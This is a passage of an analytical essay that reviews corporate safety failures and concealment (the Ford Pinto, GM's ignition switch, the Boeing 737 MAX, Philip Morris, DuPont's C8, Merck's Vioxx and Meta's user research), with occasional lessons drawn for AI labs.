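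The Pinto fires met neither condition. There were few reports, and nobody had told Gioia's office about the crash tests. One report included photographs of a burned-out Pinto in which several people had died. It disturbed him, but he filed it as routine. Later he saw a burned Pinto at a Ford depot and was so revolted that he put the case to his department despite the limited evidence. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall.

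The office eventually learned of the crash tests and reviewed the case again, this time comparing the Pinto with rival small cars. It found that the Pinto was "merely the worst of a bad lot", with a tank that ruptured at only slightly lower speeds than theirs. Gioia and his colleagues again voted against a recall.

Someone with a hundred cases to sort needs some rule like Gioia's, but a rule based on frequency will miss rare but severe dangers. Comparing the Pinto with rival cars was a worse mistake, because repairing a Pinto protects the people inside it however badly other cars perform. Such a comparison does make sense for an AI model's dangerous capabilities.

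Gioia, who became a professor of management, blames what psychologists call scripts, which are learned routines for interpreting and responding to situations. His script for recalls did not include asking whether a decision was ethical, and months of practice had taught him to suppress his feelings about the injuries. He concedes this explanation may be self-serving. But he owned a Pinto throughout this period and then sold it to his sister, so he probably didn't think it was a firetrap.

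Gioia left Ford in 1975. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation after a magazine exposé in 1977. The following year it determined that the Pinto was defective, and Ford recalled the cars from model years 1971 to 1976. An Indiana jury later acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers.

### What Ford's cost-benefit memo was about

That exposé, Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), is the source of the best-known version of the story. It claimed that Ford waited eight years to improve the car because an internal analysis that put a price on human life had shown that improving it sooner wouldn't be profitable. The figures below come from the Ford memo reproduced in the article, with the multiplication worked through.

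| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars to modify | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks to modify | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
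| **Total cost** | | | **$137.5 million** |

The cost is nearly 2.8 times the benefit. The two would be equal if each life were valued at about $690,000, more than three times the figure Ford used.

The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that most people had misunderstood this memo. Ford wrote it in 1973 for the road safety regulator to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over, and its heading refers to a rollover test. It covered a year's sales of cars and light trucks by every manufacturer in the United States, and it took its value for a life from the regulator. So the 180 deaths were not deaths in Pintos hit from behind, and $11 was not the price of fixing a Pinto. The Pinto had been on sale since 1970, so a memo from 1973 can't have guided its design. Gioia, who worked at Ford at the time, repeats the popular version.

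Schwartz also argued that the Pinto's overall death rate was fairly ordinary for a small car of its time, although it did worse in fires after rear-end collisions. His correction removes the most notorious piece of evidence against Ford but leaves the rest in place. The appeals court wrote that Ford had put off the fixes by "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits", citing the crash tests, Copp's testimony and the report from the April 1971 meeting. There is good evidence that executives knew the tank was weak and chose to save a few dollars a car, but not that they calculated how many Pinto owners would burn and decided that this would cost less than fixing the tank.

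The difference matters to any company that has to compare risks with costs. The regulator accepted calculations like this one. A lab that never makes them will still trade safety against cost, but less carefully. Unfortunately, many companies seem to have learned from the Pinto not to write the calculation down.

### GM's ignition switch

GM's defective ignition switch turned so easily that a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the key out of the "Run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the power steering and power brakes stopped working, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM admitted the facts in the table below in a settlement with prosecutors, which is attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. The detail about who read the trooper's report comes from MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch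 from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

| Date | What people learned | What GM did |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Tests showed that the switch turned more easily than GM's specification allowed | The engineer in charge approved it anyway |
| 2004–05 | Customers, journalists and two GM safety executives experienced the sudden shutdowns | Rejected several fixes and told dealers to advise customers to lighten their key rings |
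| Early 2007 | A Wisconsin state trooper and an Indiana University team linked the switch to airbags that had failed in a fatal crash | Had the trooper's report on file, but none of the engineers investigating the switch recalled seeing it until 2014 |
| 2011 | GM lawyers and engineers noticed an ignition "anomaly" in several crashes where airbags had failed | Assigned an investigator |
| May 2012 | Measurements in a salvage yard confirmed that the switches turned too easily | Kept the matter out of the normal recall process |
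| April 2013 | A victim's lawyer showed GM that later cars had a different switch | Waited for an outside expert to study it |
| February 2014 | | Announced a recall |

The board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why this had taken so long. Part of his explanation was that GM's staff had labeled the stalling a matter of customer convenience or, as MPR News reports it, "customer satisfaction". They reasoned that a driver whose engine had stalled could still, with effort, steer the car to the side of the road.

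GM engineers would have had to fix a defect labeled a safety issue almost regardless of the price, but they could reject a fix for one labeled a convenience issue if it wasn't "an acceptable business case". They rejected a new key design on those grounds, though it cost less than a dollar a car. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance objected that losing power steering and brakes was dangerous in itself and that cost shouldn't count, but he lost the argument. An AI lab could make the same mistake by treating reports that a chatbot encourages delusions as complaints about its tone.

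The engineers who chose the label didn't realise that a car in "Accessory" or "Off" had no working airbags, but GM admitted that some of its employees had understood this since 2001. One group knew that the switch slipped, and another knew that this disabled the airbags. Nobody at GM connected the two facts for years, but under the Bank of New England ruling a court could treat the company as having known both.

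### The committees and the missing part number

GM had committees for spotting when a problem in one part of a vehicle affected another. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (Valukas, 2014) describes one that included engineers from across the vehicle for this purpose. In March 2005 this committee received a presentation with two "best solutions", neither of which improved the ignition switch. NAFUSA, an association of former prosecutors, quotes Valukas's findings in *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). He found that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees", and he could not identify anyone who had made a decision.

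Recalls went through a separate decision process. An investigator first presented a suspected defect at a weekly review attended by two managers and a lawyer. If they thought it might affect safety, a team gathered the information needed for a recall and a committee made a preliminary decision. Three vice presidents then made the final decision. No employee could report a safety defect to the regulator until the vice presidents had voted, usually about a week after the earlier committees considered it.

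That arrangement could be fast, but it made the five-day reporting deadline easy to avoid, because the five days began only with that decision. By the spring of 2012, GM's safety director and a senior safety lawyer knew that the switch could disable airbags, yet nobody submitted the matter even to the first review. Instead, a vice president acting as "executive champion" led separate meetings. GM admitted that staff had kept the matter outside the normal process until the company could "fully package, present, explain, and handle the deadly problem".

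In November 2013, GM told the regulator how promptly it dealt with safety defects, reporting an average of 13 days between a case entering its formal process and a recall decision. The ignition switch case had entered that process two days before the report, after about 804 days of formal investigation. GM took another 87 days from that entry to decide on a recall.

In April 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer who had approved the original switch, made the investigation harder by authorising a stiffer replacement under the same part number. Investigators later noticed that the airbag failures stopped with newer cars, but their records showed the same part in both. When they asked DeGiorgio in 2012 what had changed, he said that nothing relevant had. An expert working for the family of a woman killed in Georgia discovered the change by comparing two switches. DeGiorgio denied under oath that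 he knew of any change, then took two switches apart the next day and saw the difference. He said he told his boss and another supervisor, who advised him to leave it to the lawyers.

An engineer had recorded the change in a note in March 2007, but nobody investigating the airbags found it. AI labs can create the same problem by updating a model without changing its name. Anyone who later looked at complaints from before and after the update would think they were about the same product.

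Some of the delay came from staff wanting to explain to the regulator exactly why older cars had the fault and newer ones didn't, and to have enough parts ready. These were real concerns, since owners who learn of a defect that nobody can yet repair may have to stop driving. But GM could have warned owners to take nonessential items off their key rings, as it had recommended in 2005 when it thought the problem was harmless. After the spring of 2012, its dealers sold about 800 used cars with the defective switch, with certificates stating that the ignition had passed inspection. A 23-year-old man died in Quebec in June 2013 when his Cobalt's airbag didn't inflate.

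GM first recalled about 700,000 cars over a faulty ignition switch, then expanded the recall to more than two million by March 2014. It dismissed 15 employees and later changed how staff report safety concerns. In 2015 it paid $900 million and admitted failing to tell the regulator about the defect and misleading customers. Prosecutors charged the company with concealment and fraud but agreed to drop the charges after three years if it kept to the agreement. They had to use fraud laws because Congress has set no criminal penalty for reporting a car defect late. By then GM had acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch might have disabled the front airbags. Bloomberg (2015) linked at least 124 deaths to the switch and reported that no individuals faced charges.

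### Did the Valukas report protect GM's leaders?

Valukas concluded that GM failed through incompetence and neglect, that there was no cover-up, and that top executives, including the chief executive, Mary Barra, didn't know about the switch until December 2013. He told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) that his team had interviewed more than 230 people and collected over 41 million documents.

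The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, sent Valukas a letter accusing him of constructing a defence against criminal charges. Its best evidence was a separate recall that a senior GM committee decided on in May 2004, of some 2002 sport utility vehicles that could stall because of an electrical fault. According to Valukas, GM's engineers concluded that same year that stalling wasn't a safety issue. GM had also lost a court case about stalling in the 1970s. The group complained that Valukas had ignored 2,039 reports of deaths and injuries that GM had filed with the regulator about the recalled cars. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* added that he had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker switch rather than a safer one.

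The 2004 recall makes it hard to believe that GM as a whole thought stalling was harmless, though it doesn't prove that the Cobalt's engineers were lying. The regulator agreed at the time that stalls were not always a safety defect, and the recalled vehicles had a further fault that could stop them from restarting. GM's later admissions give another reason to doubt that it thought stalling was harmless. In March 2010 it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault and accepted that losing power steering was a safety defect in itself. Its engineers had known since at least 2004 that the bad switch also caused a loss of power steering.

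Diana DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman, raised another objection at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). She said Valukas's report named no senior leader as responsible. Barra had been in charge of product development since 2011, and the vehicle safety staff reported to her directly or indirectly. DeGette found it alarming if the most senior executives really hadn't known, and said that not knowing didn't absolve them.

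Valukas was not independent either. He marked his report as protected by attorney-client privilege, and prosecutors addressed GM's 2015 settlement agreement to him and two colleagues as GM's lawyers. This doesn't show that he got the facts wrong, and much of what GM later admitted matches his account. But his finding that there was no cover-up seems too generous given GM's admission that staff kept the defect out of the recall process while giving the regulator misleading presentations. The only accounts of what the chief executive knew still come from people with a reason to protect GM, though no evidence has emerged to contradict them.

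### The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had a software feature called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died.

According to the final report of the House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged that the result would be catastrophic. In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the aircraft. Boeing decided that the alert wasn't necessary for safety, and this classification, like GM's label, allowed the company to put off fixing the fault until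 a later update. It didn't tell the regulator or airlines about the fault until after the Lion Air crash.

After the crash, everyone at Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, could see that the problem was dangerous. Within ten days, Boeing had issued a bulletin and the FAA had ordered airlines to tell pilots to respond with an existing procedure for a malfunctioning tail. Boeing began work on a software fix, and both Boeing and the FAA allowed the aircraft to keep flying in the meantime.

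In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if nobody fixed the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. That estimate covered several decades and included thousands of aircraft that Boeing hadn't yet built. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. At that rate, the roughly 350 aircraft flying that winter would have a 1% to 2% risk of another crash over five months. Officials who expected a fix within months could therefore accept the estimate and still let the aircraft keep flying.

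The weak point was the estimated crash rate. The 737 MAX had entered service only in 2017 and had crashed once in, at most, a few hundred aircraft-years. One crash is too few to calculate a rate from, but it should have made officials doubt any estimate that implied one crash in 10,000 aircraft-years. The estimate also assumed that almost every crew would recognise the fault and respond correctly within seconds, with several alarms sounding at once. The Lion Air pilots hadn't managed this, although they hadn't had the new warning.

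On March 10, 2019, the same software forced down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. Its pilots had the warning and followed part of the procedure, but they couldn't regain control. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the company would have decided differently after the first crash if it had known what it later learned. That may be true, and people tend to overestimate how predictable a disaster was once it has happened, but Boeing had the main inputs to the estimate and chose to rely on pilots.

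In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS before the aircraft entered service, while the regulator was deciding what training pilots needed. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year. By contrast, the decision to keep the aircraft flying after the Lion Air crash was largely a bad judgement that Boeing and the FAA made together, when both already knew of the main danger.

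### Concealment and failure to recognise a danger

Companies often change the words staff use for a danger before they change anything else. At Ford, Gioia recalls, the legal office forbade public use of "problem", even in service bulletins, because it suggested the company was at fault. Staff had to write "condition" instead, and "failure" was also forbidden. More than 30 years later, GM's training material gave engineers much the same advice, and suggested replacing "defect" with "does not perform to design". Such rules have an innocent reason, since lawyers do quote careless phrases out of context. But if engineers have to describe a fatal fire and a loose trim panel in the same bland terms, a busy manager can't tell which report to read first.

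GM's 2005 bulletin to dealers was a clearer case of concealment. An earlier notice had told dealers that the engine could stall, but the manager in charge of investigations had the word "stall" removed from the new one because he didn't want to attract the regulator's attention. A dealer who searched for "stall" after a customer complained would not find the bulletin. Over nine years, only about 430 customers received the free key insert it offered.

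That manager may have believed that stalling wasn't dangerous. People can hide something they think is harmless, and then outsiders who never hear about it can't correct their mistake. When GM told reporters in June 2005 that the shutdowns weren't a safety concern, a Cleveland newspaper called the claim "pretty funny". The regulator might have reacted the same way.

Some GM employees told Valukas's team that they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the lawyers didn't want them to. The investigators found no such order. Employees had passed the belief to one another for years, so no single person had decided to hide anything, but the effect was similar. Staff who joined an investigation late couldn't learn what their predecessors had ruled out, and Valukas couldn't establish who had decided what. The Pinto case helps explain the habit, since the report from Ford's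 April 1971 meeting helped Grimshaw's lawyers prove what management knew.

When responsibility is spread across departments, a company can fail to act on a defect without anyone being dishonest. Barra described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. In July 2012 a newly hired GM lawyer asked colleagues why the company hadn't recalled the Cobalt. They said that the engineers were working on a solution, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. Each department could point to another that was handling the matter. The two Ford engineers who told Copp that they were powerless were in a similar position, except that the executives above them had already seen the evidence.

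DeGiorgio's unchanged part number shows how hard it can be to judge intent. He broke GM's rules and later gave investigators false answers, which looks like concealment. But Fortune (2014) saw no evidence that he was planning an alibi, he has said he doesn't remember authorising the change, and other engineers knew about it at the time. An honest engineer in a hurry could have forgotten to update the number and harmed the investigation just as much.

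The best evidence of concealment is a difference between what people tell each other and what they tell outsiders. In 2012, GM's staff discussed a deadly defect among themselves while describing an exemplary recall process to the regulator. Most of the preceding decade looks more like a failure to recognise the danger, with exceptions such as the word missing from the 2005 bulletin. The threat of prosecution might have changed what GM's staff did after 2012, but it would have done little to change what Gioia did, because he saw nothing to hide. He needed the crash-test results when the first fire reports arrived, and a rule requiring deaths in low-speed crashes to be reviewed, however few there were.

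## Records of harm found by a company's own researchers: tobacco, C8, Vioxx and Meta

Gioia judged the first Pinto fires without the crash-test results that others at Ford already had. At the tobacco companies, DuPont, Merck and Meta, by contrast, the companies' own scientists ran the studies and senior people heard the results, so the arguments since have been about what those people believed the results meant and why the public heard so little about the findings.

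### Nicotine research at Philip Morris

In 1980 the cigarette maker Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, and test substitutes for nicotine. The company wanted to sell a safer cigarette, using a molecule that kept nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain but put less strain on the heart. DeNoble described the work under oath in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, which the US government submitted in its case against the tobacco industry. This is one witness's account, but the government supported parts of it with the laboratory's own reports.

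To test whether rats found nicotine rewarding, DeNoble gave each of 18 rats a tube in a vein and a choice of two levers, one that delivered nicotine and one that did nothing. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more and more and kept pressing it. When the researchers cut the dose, the rats pressed it even more often. Rats given a drug that blocks nicotine in the brain didn't press the lever for nicotine, while rats given a drug that blocks it only outside the brain kept pressing as before.

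This did not prove that cigarettes are addictive. Rats worked less hard for nicotine than for cocaine, and DeNoble told managers in memos that a rewarding drug is not necessarily addictive. In other experiments, his rats behaved normally after he took the nicotine away, which at the time counted as evidence against addiction. A manager in 1982 could honestly have called the question unsettled.

Philip Morris's decisions are harder to defend. DeNoble reported to his superiors every week and presented the work at the New York headquarters in late 1982. He remembers Ross Millhiser, one of the company's most senior executives, asking why he should risk a billion-dollar industry on rats pressing a lever. The company approved a paper on the study in January 1983, and a journal accepted it. In July two managers told DeNoble to withdraw it. The only result they ever encouraged him to publish was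 the one showing no withdrawal symptoms.

That November the president of Philip Morris USA watched the rat experiment and asked whether it meant nicotine was addicting. DeNoble says a company lawyer told him not to answer. On April 5, 1984, a manager praised the team's work, then closed the laboratory the same afternoon and had DeNoble kill the animals. DeNoble says he was told the laboratory was closed because its research was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

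DeNoble's confidentiality agreement had no end date, and in 1985 Philip Morris refused him permission to publish. He told his story to a congressional subcommittee on April 28, 1994. Two weeks earlier, the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn to the same subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

### The judgment against the tobacco companies

The U.S. government sued the main cigarette makers in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress wrote for organised crime. After a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler made more than 4,000 findings of fact and held that the government had proved its case by "overwhelming evidence", as she recalled in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016).

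Kessler traced the scheme to 1953, when the presidents of five rival companies met to plan a joint response to public worry about smoking. In January 1954 the companies ran a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country, stating that cigarettes were not a proven cause of lung cancer and promising money for objective research. By then the companies had documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief summarising the findings, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. They maintained for more than 40 years that the link with cancer was an open question.

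In her 2006 opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Kessler wrote that different tobacco companies at different times "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents to protect themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation (reprinted in Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco*, 2009). She found fraud in most of the areas at issue, but not all.

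In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the tobacco companies argued that the government had failed to meet the specific requirements of the racketeering law. On appeal, they attacked Kessler's legal reasoning, but their lawyer told the court that they had not challenged any of her factual findings, though they disagreed with them. The court upheld her ruling on liability in all significant respects in 2009, so the record of what the companies knew is firmer than any other in this section.

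The appeals court also doubted that collective knowledge, the theory used against the Bank of New England, can prove a company's intent to deceive. It did not have to decide the question, because Kessler could infer that chief executives, vice presidents and heads of research knew about their companies' studies and approved public statements that contradicted those studies. A public denial therefore carries much more legal risk for a lab once the contrary result has reached a vice president.

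Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, keep their internal documents open to the public and stop describing cigarettes as "light" or "low tar". She could not order them to give up past profits because an appeals court had ruled that out in 2005. The largest payments came from a separate 1998 settlement, in which the companies promised 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

### DuPont and the babies of its Teflon workers

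DuPont bought C8, also known as PFOA, from 3M and used it to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981, 3M told DuPont that rats exposed to C8 in the womb had been born with eye defects. DuPont moved about 50 women out of the area where they might be exposed to C8 and looked at seven recent births among its Teflon workers. Two of the babies had eye defects, according to Nathaniel Rich in the New York Times Magazine (2016). One of them, Bucky Bailey, also had only one nostril. DuPont also found C8 in the blood of pregnant workers, at least one of whom had passed it to her fetus.

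If two babies in every thousand have such eye defects, the chance of seeing at least two among seven is about 1 in 12,000. But "eye defect" is a loose category, and if one baby in a hundred has something that would count, the chance rises to about 1 in 500. Either figure would justify a proper study. Eye defects had also been reported in rats before anyone looked at the babies, so DuPont had not simply searched the records until it found a cluster.

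DuPont did not tell the public. Some of the evidence then weakened. Scientists came to think that the rats' apparent eye defects resulted from the way technicians had cut the tissue, and DuPont's own rat study found no birth defects. The company let women return to the area. According to Sharon Lerner in The Intercept (2015), it also dropped a larger study it had planned of workers' pregnancies.

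As part of a lawsuit settlement with DuPont, an independent panel of epidemiologists later studied the people living around the plant, using data on about 69,000 of them. By 2012 it had found probable links between C8 and six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and thyroid disease, but no probable link with birth defects. The 1981 result may therefore have been a false alarm about a chemical that was dangerous in other ways. DuPont could not have known that in 1981, and a company that properly follows up a false alarm may find the real danger.

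### The 1984 meeting

In 1984 DuPont found C8 in tap water that its employees had collected from communities near the plant. That May, managers met at headquarters to decide what to do. The minutes, released through legal discovery, record a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of C8 did not harm people. Managers found the available ways of cutting emissions economically unattractive, but expected that the company's legal and medical departments would probably want to eliminate C8 entirely. They noted that DuPont was already liable for 32 years of past use, and treated the decision as a question of how much liability continued use would add. DuPont continued to use C8, in growing amounts.

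*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), by Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, concludes that polluting was the profitable choice for DuPont, given a plausible chance of getting caught, even though preventing the pollution would have cost less than the harm to people's health. The paper rules out ignorance or poor supervision of managers as the reason for this decision. Regulators, courts and customers could not deter DuPont because it held most of the information. This is an after-the-fact reconstruction, and the managers may have believed what they recorded about low doses. But by about 1991 DuPont's scientists had set an internal limit for drinking water of one part per billion, and the company found one district's water at three times that limit and did not tell the residents.

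The facts came out because a farmer whose cattle were dying hired a lawyer, Rob Bilott. In 2001 Bilott sent the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a letter of more than 900 pages with the documents he had obtained. American chemical companies must promptly report to the agency any information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The EPA alleged that from June 1981 to March 2001 DuPont had withheld the evidence about pregnant workers, and that it had also withheld evidence about the water.

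DuPont replied that it had read the reporting rules differently from the EPA. It paid $16.5 million in 2005 without admitting liability. This was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but by Rich's account it was less than 2% of what DuPont earned from C8 that year. Private lawsuits over C8 cost far more. In 2016 a federal jury in Ohio awarded a man with testicular cancer $5.1 million in compensation and $500,000 in punitive damages. The following year DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle roughly 3,550 claims, again without admitting wrongdoing.

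### Heart attacks in a trial of Vioxx

Merck started selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its main advantage was that it was easier on the stomach than older drugs, and Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to prove it. Researchers gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems but more heart attacks. The table shows these results alongside those of APPROVe, the trial that led Merck to withdraw the drug.

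| | VIGOR (2000) | APPROVe (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,076, with rheumatoid arthritis | 2,586, with a history of colon polyps |
| Daily dose of Vioxx | 50 mg | 25 mg |
| Compared with | Naproxen | Placebo |
| Events counted | Heart attacks | Heart attacks, strokes and other problems from blood clots |
| Vioxx group | 20 | 46 |
| Comparison group | 4 | 26 |

If the two drugs in VIGOR had been equally safe, a split in heart attacks as uneven as 20 to 4 would have occurred by chance in about one in 650 trials. The difference was almost certainly real, but Vioxx might have caused heart attacks or naproxen might have prevented them. Merck announced the difference within weeks of learning of it and attributed it to naproxen.

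The idea that naproxen prevented heart attacks had some support. Naproxen thins the blood in somewhat the same way as aspirin, and when Merck pooled 23 other trials in 2001, Vioxx patients had no more heart attacks and strokes than patients on placebo, although many of those trials were short. But to explain the whole difference between the Vioxx and naproxen patients, naproxen would have had to prevent 16 of every 20 heart attacks, and aspirin prevents well under half.

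Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote in an email on the day he saw the results that the heart problems were "clearly there" and came from the way Vioxx worked, as Merck's scientists had feared. Merck says he changed his mind after looking at more data.

The paper on VIGOR, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000, reported only 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. In 2005 the journal's editors wrote in a statement of concern that at least two authors, both Merck employees, had known about the other three for months before publication. All three patients had been at low risk of heart disease, and leaving them out supported the paper's claim that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack only in people who should already have been taking aspirin.

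The researchers replied that the three heart attacks had happened after the trial's cut-off date for heart problems, and that Merck had reported them to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in October 2000. The editors were not persuaded, because the trial had stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, which Vioxx was meant to reduce.

Merck was less careful in its marketing than in its research. In May 2001 it issued a press release headed "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Vioxx". That September, the FDA called this claim "simply incomprehensible" given the results of the VIGOR trial. The label did not describe the heart attacks until April 2002.

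### Why Merck acted in 2004

Merck began the APPROVe trial to find out whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. In September 2004 an outside monitoring board recommended stopping the trial, because clotting problems were nearly twice as common on Vioxx as on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide a week later. Vioxx was bringing in about $2.5 billion a year, and Merck's shares fell by more than a quarter that day. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company could probably have kept selling Vioxx with a stronger warning, but patients had alternatives.

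Oddly, the smaller relative risk had the larger effect on Merck's decisions. The best explanation is that the second trial compared Vioxx with a placebo. Merck had attributed the first result to the comparison drug protecting the heart, which a placebo cannot do. Merck had also told doctors for four years that placebo was the right comparison, so it could hardly reject a placebo-controlled result. The monitoring board is a weaker explanation, since the first trial, VIGOR, had one too. Money explains little, because Merck had billions at stake both times.

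This account is fairly favorable to Merck, whose staff seem to have applied a consistent standard of evidence but did little to gather the evidence it required. In 2000, according to the New York Times (2004), Merck's executives considered a trial designed to test the risk to the heart, and a slide for their meeting stated that there was no compelling marketing need for one. So Merck got the evidence four years later, by accident, from a trial about polyps. FDA researchers estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

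Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault. In 2011 it paid another $950 million to the federal government and several states. It pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, but did not admit the government's civil allegation that it had made misleading statements about the drug's safety for the heart.

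### Meta's research on its users

Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have for years studied how the apps affect people's moods and self-image. Much of what outsiders know about the early work comes from documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, copied and gave to the Wall Street Journal in 2021. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta answered that the press had misread the result, because the figure covered only girls who already had this problem. It added that for every difficulty in the survey except body image, 11 of the 12, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

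The correction is fair, but a survey of this kind can't establish how Instagram affects people. That requires asking a randomly chosen group to stop using an app and comparing them with people who carry on. Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta* that Meta began work on such a project, called Mercury, in 2019. It was meant to cover political polarisation, news habits, wellbeing and social life, and did not focus on teenagers.

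In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to a court filing by American school districts that are suing Meta (Carrier Management, 2025). The filing, which quotes documents the districts obtained through discovery, alleges that Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on negative media coverage of the company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact* quotes a researcher who wrote privately that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee compared keeping quiet about it to the tobacco industry's behaviour. The filing also alleges that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed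 teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*.

Meta says the plaintiffs have picked out quotations and misunderstood them. Legal Reader reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, also defended the decision to end the Mercury study. People who believe Facebook is bad for them may say they feel better after giving it up, whatever its actual effect on them. Mercury began with a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome this problem, and Stone said the study ended because they couldn't.

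Stone's point about expectations is sound, and it applies to every experiment in which people know they have given something up, but the result still has value. In 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and also found a small improvement in wellbeing. Before the 2020 election, academics ran a much larger experiment of the same type with Meta's cooperation, and the results on users' emotions, published in 2025, again showed small improvements. Meta's cooperation counts against the claim that it tried to suppress the whole subject. But if the company doubted Mercury's result, it could have told Congress what it had found and explained its doubts.

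Meta executives received some of the research on teenagers directly. In October 2021 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about a survey of Instagram users. Among respondents aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Béjar told the Senate in 2023 that Zuckerberg never replied. Meta said that surveys of users' perceptions don't measure how often people see content that breaks its rules, and that the company works on both problems.

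### The verdicts and the settlement

In spring 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta. On March 25 the Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately designing addictive products that harmed a young user, as NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) reports. NYU academics had supplied research for the New Mexico case, so that jury also had evidence from outside the company. Plaintiffs have brought similar design claims against chatbot makers.

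A federal trial of the states' claims against Meta began on August 18, according to the California Attorney General. The states alleged that Meta had misled the public about how common and serious the risks to children were. The Star's *What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) reports that 29 of them also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent.

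The parties settled eight days later. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), which draws on the exhibits to the judgment, puts the maximum for the main agreement at $17.2 billion, paid over ten years. Meta must also limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent lifts the limit, and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m.

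Florida stayed out of the deal, and its attorney general called the money "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. The total of about $18 billion is 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or less than 1% a year if Meta pays in equal instalments over ten years. The changes to the apps may cost Meta more, because they reduce the time teenagers spend looking at advertisements.

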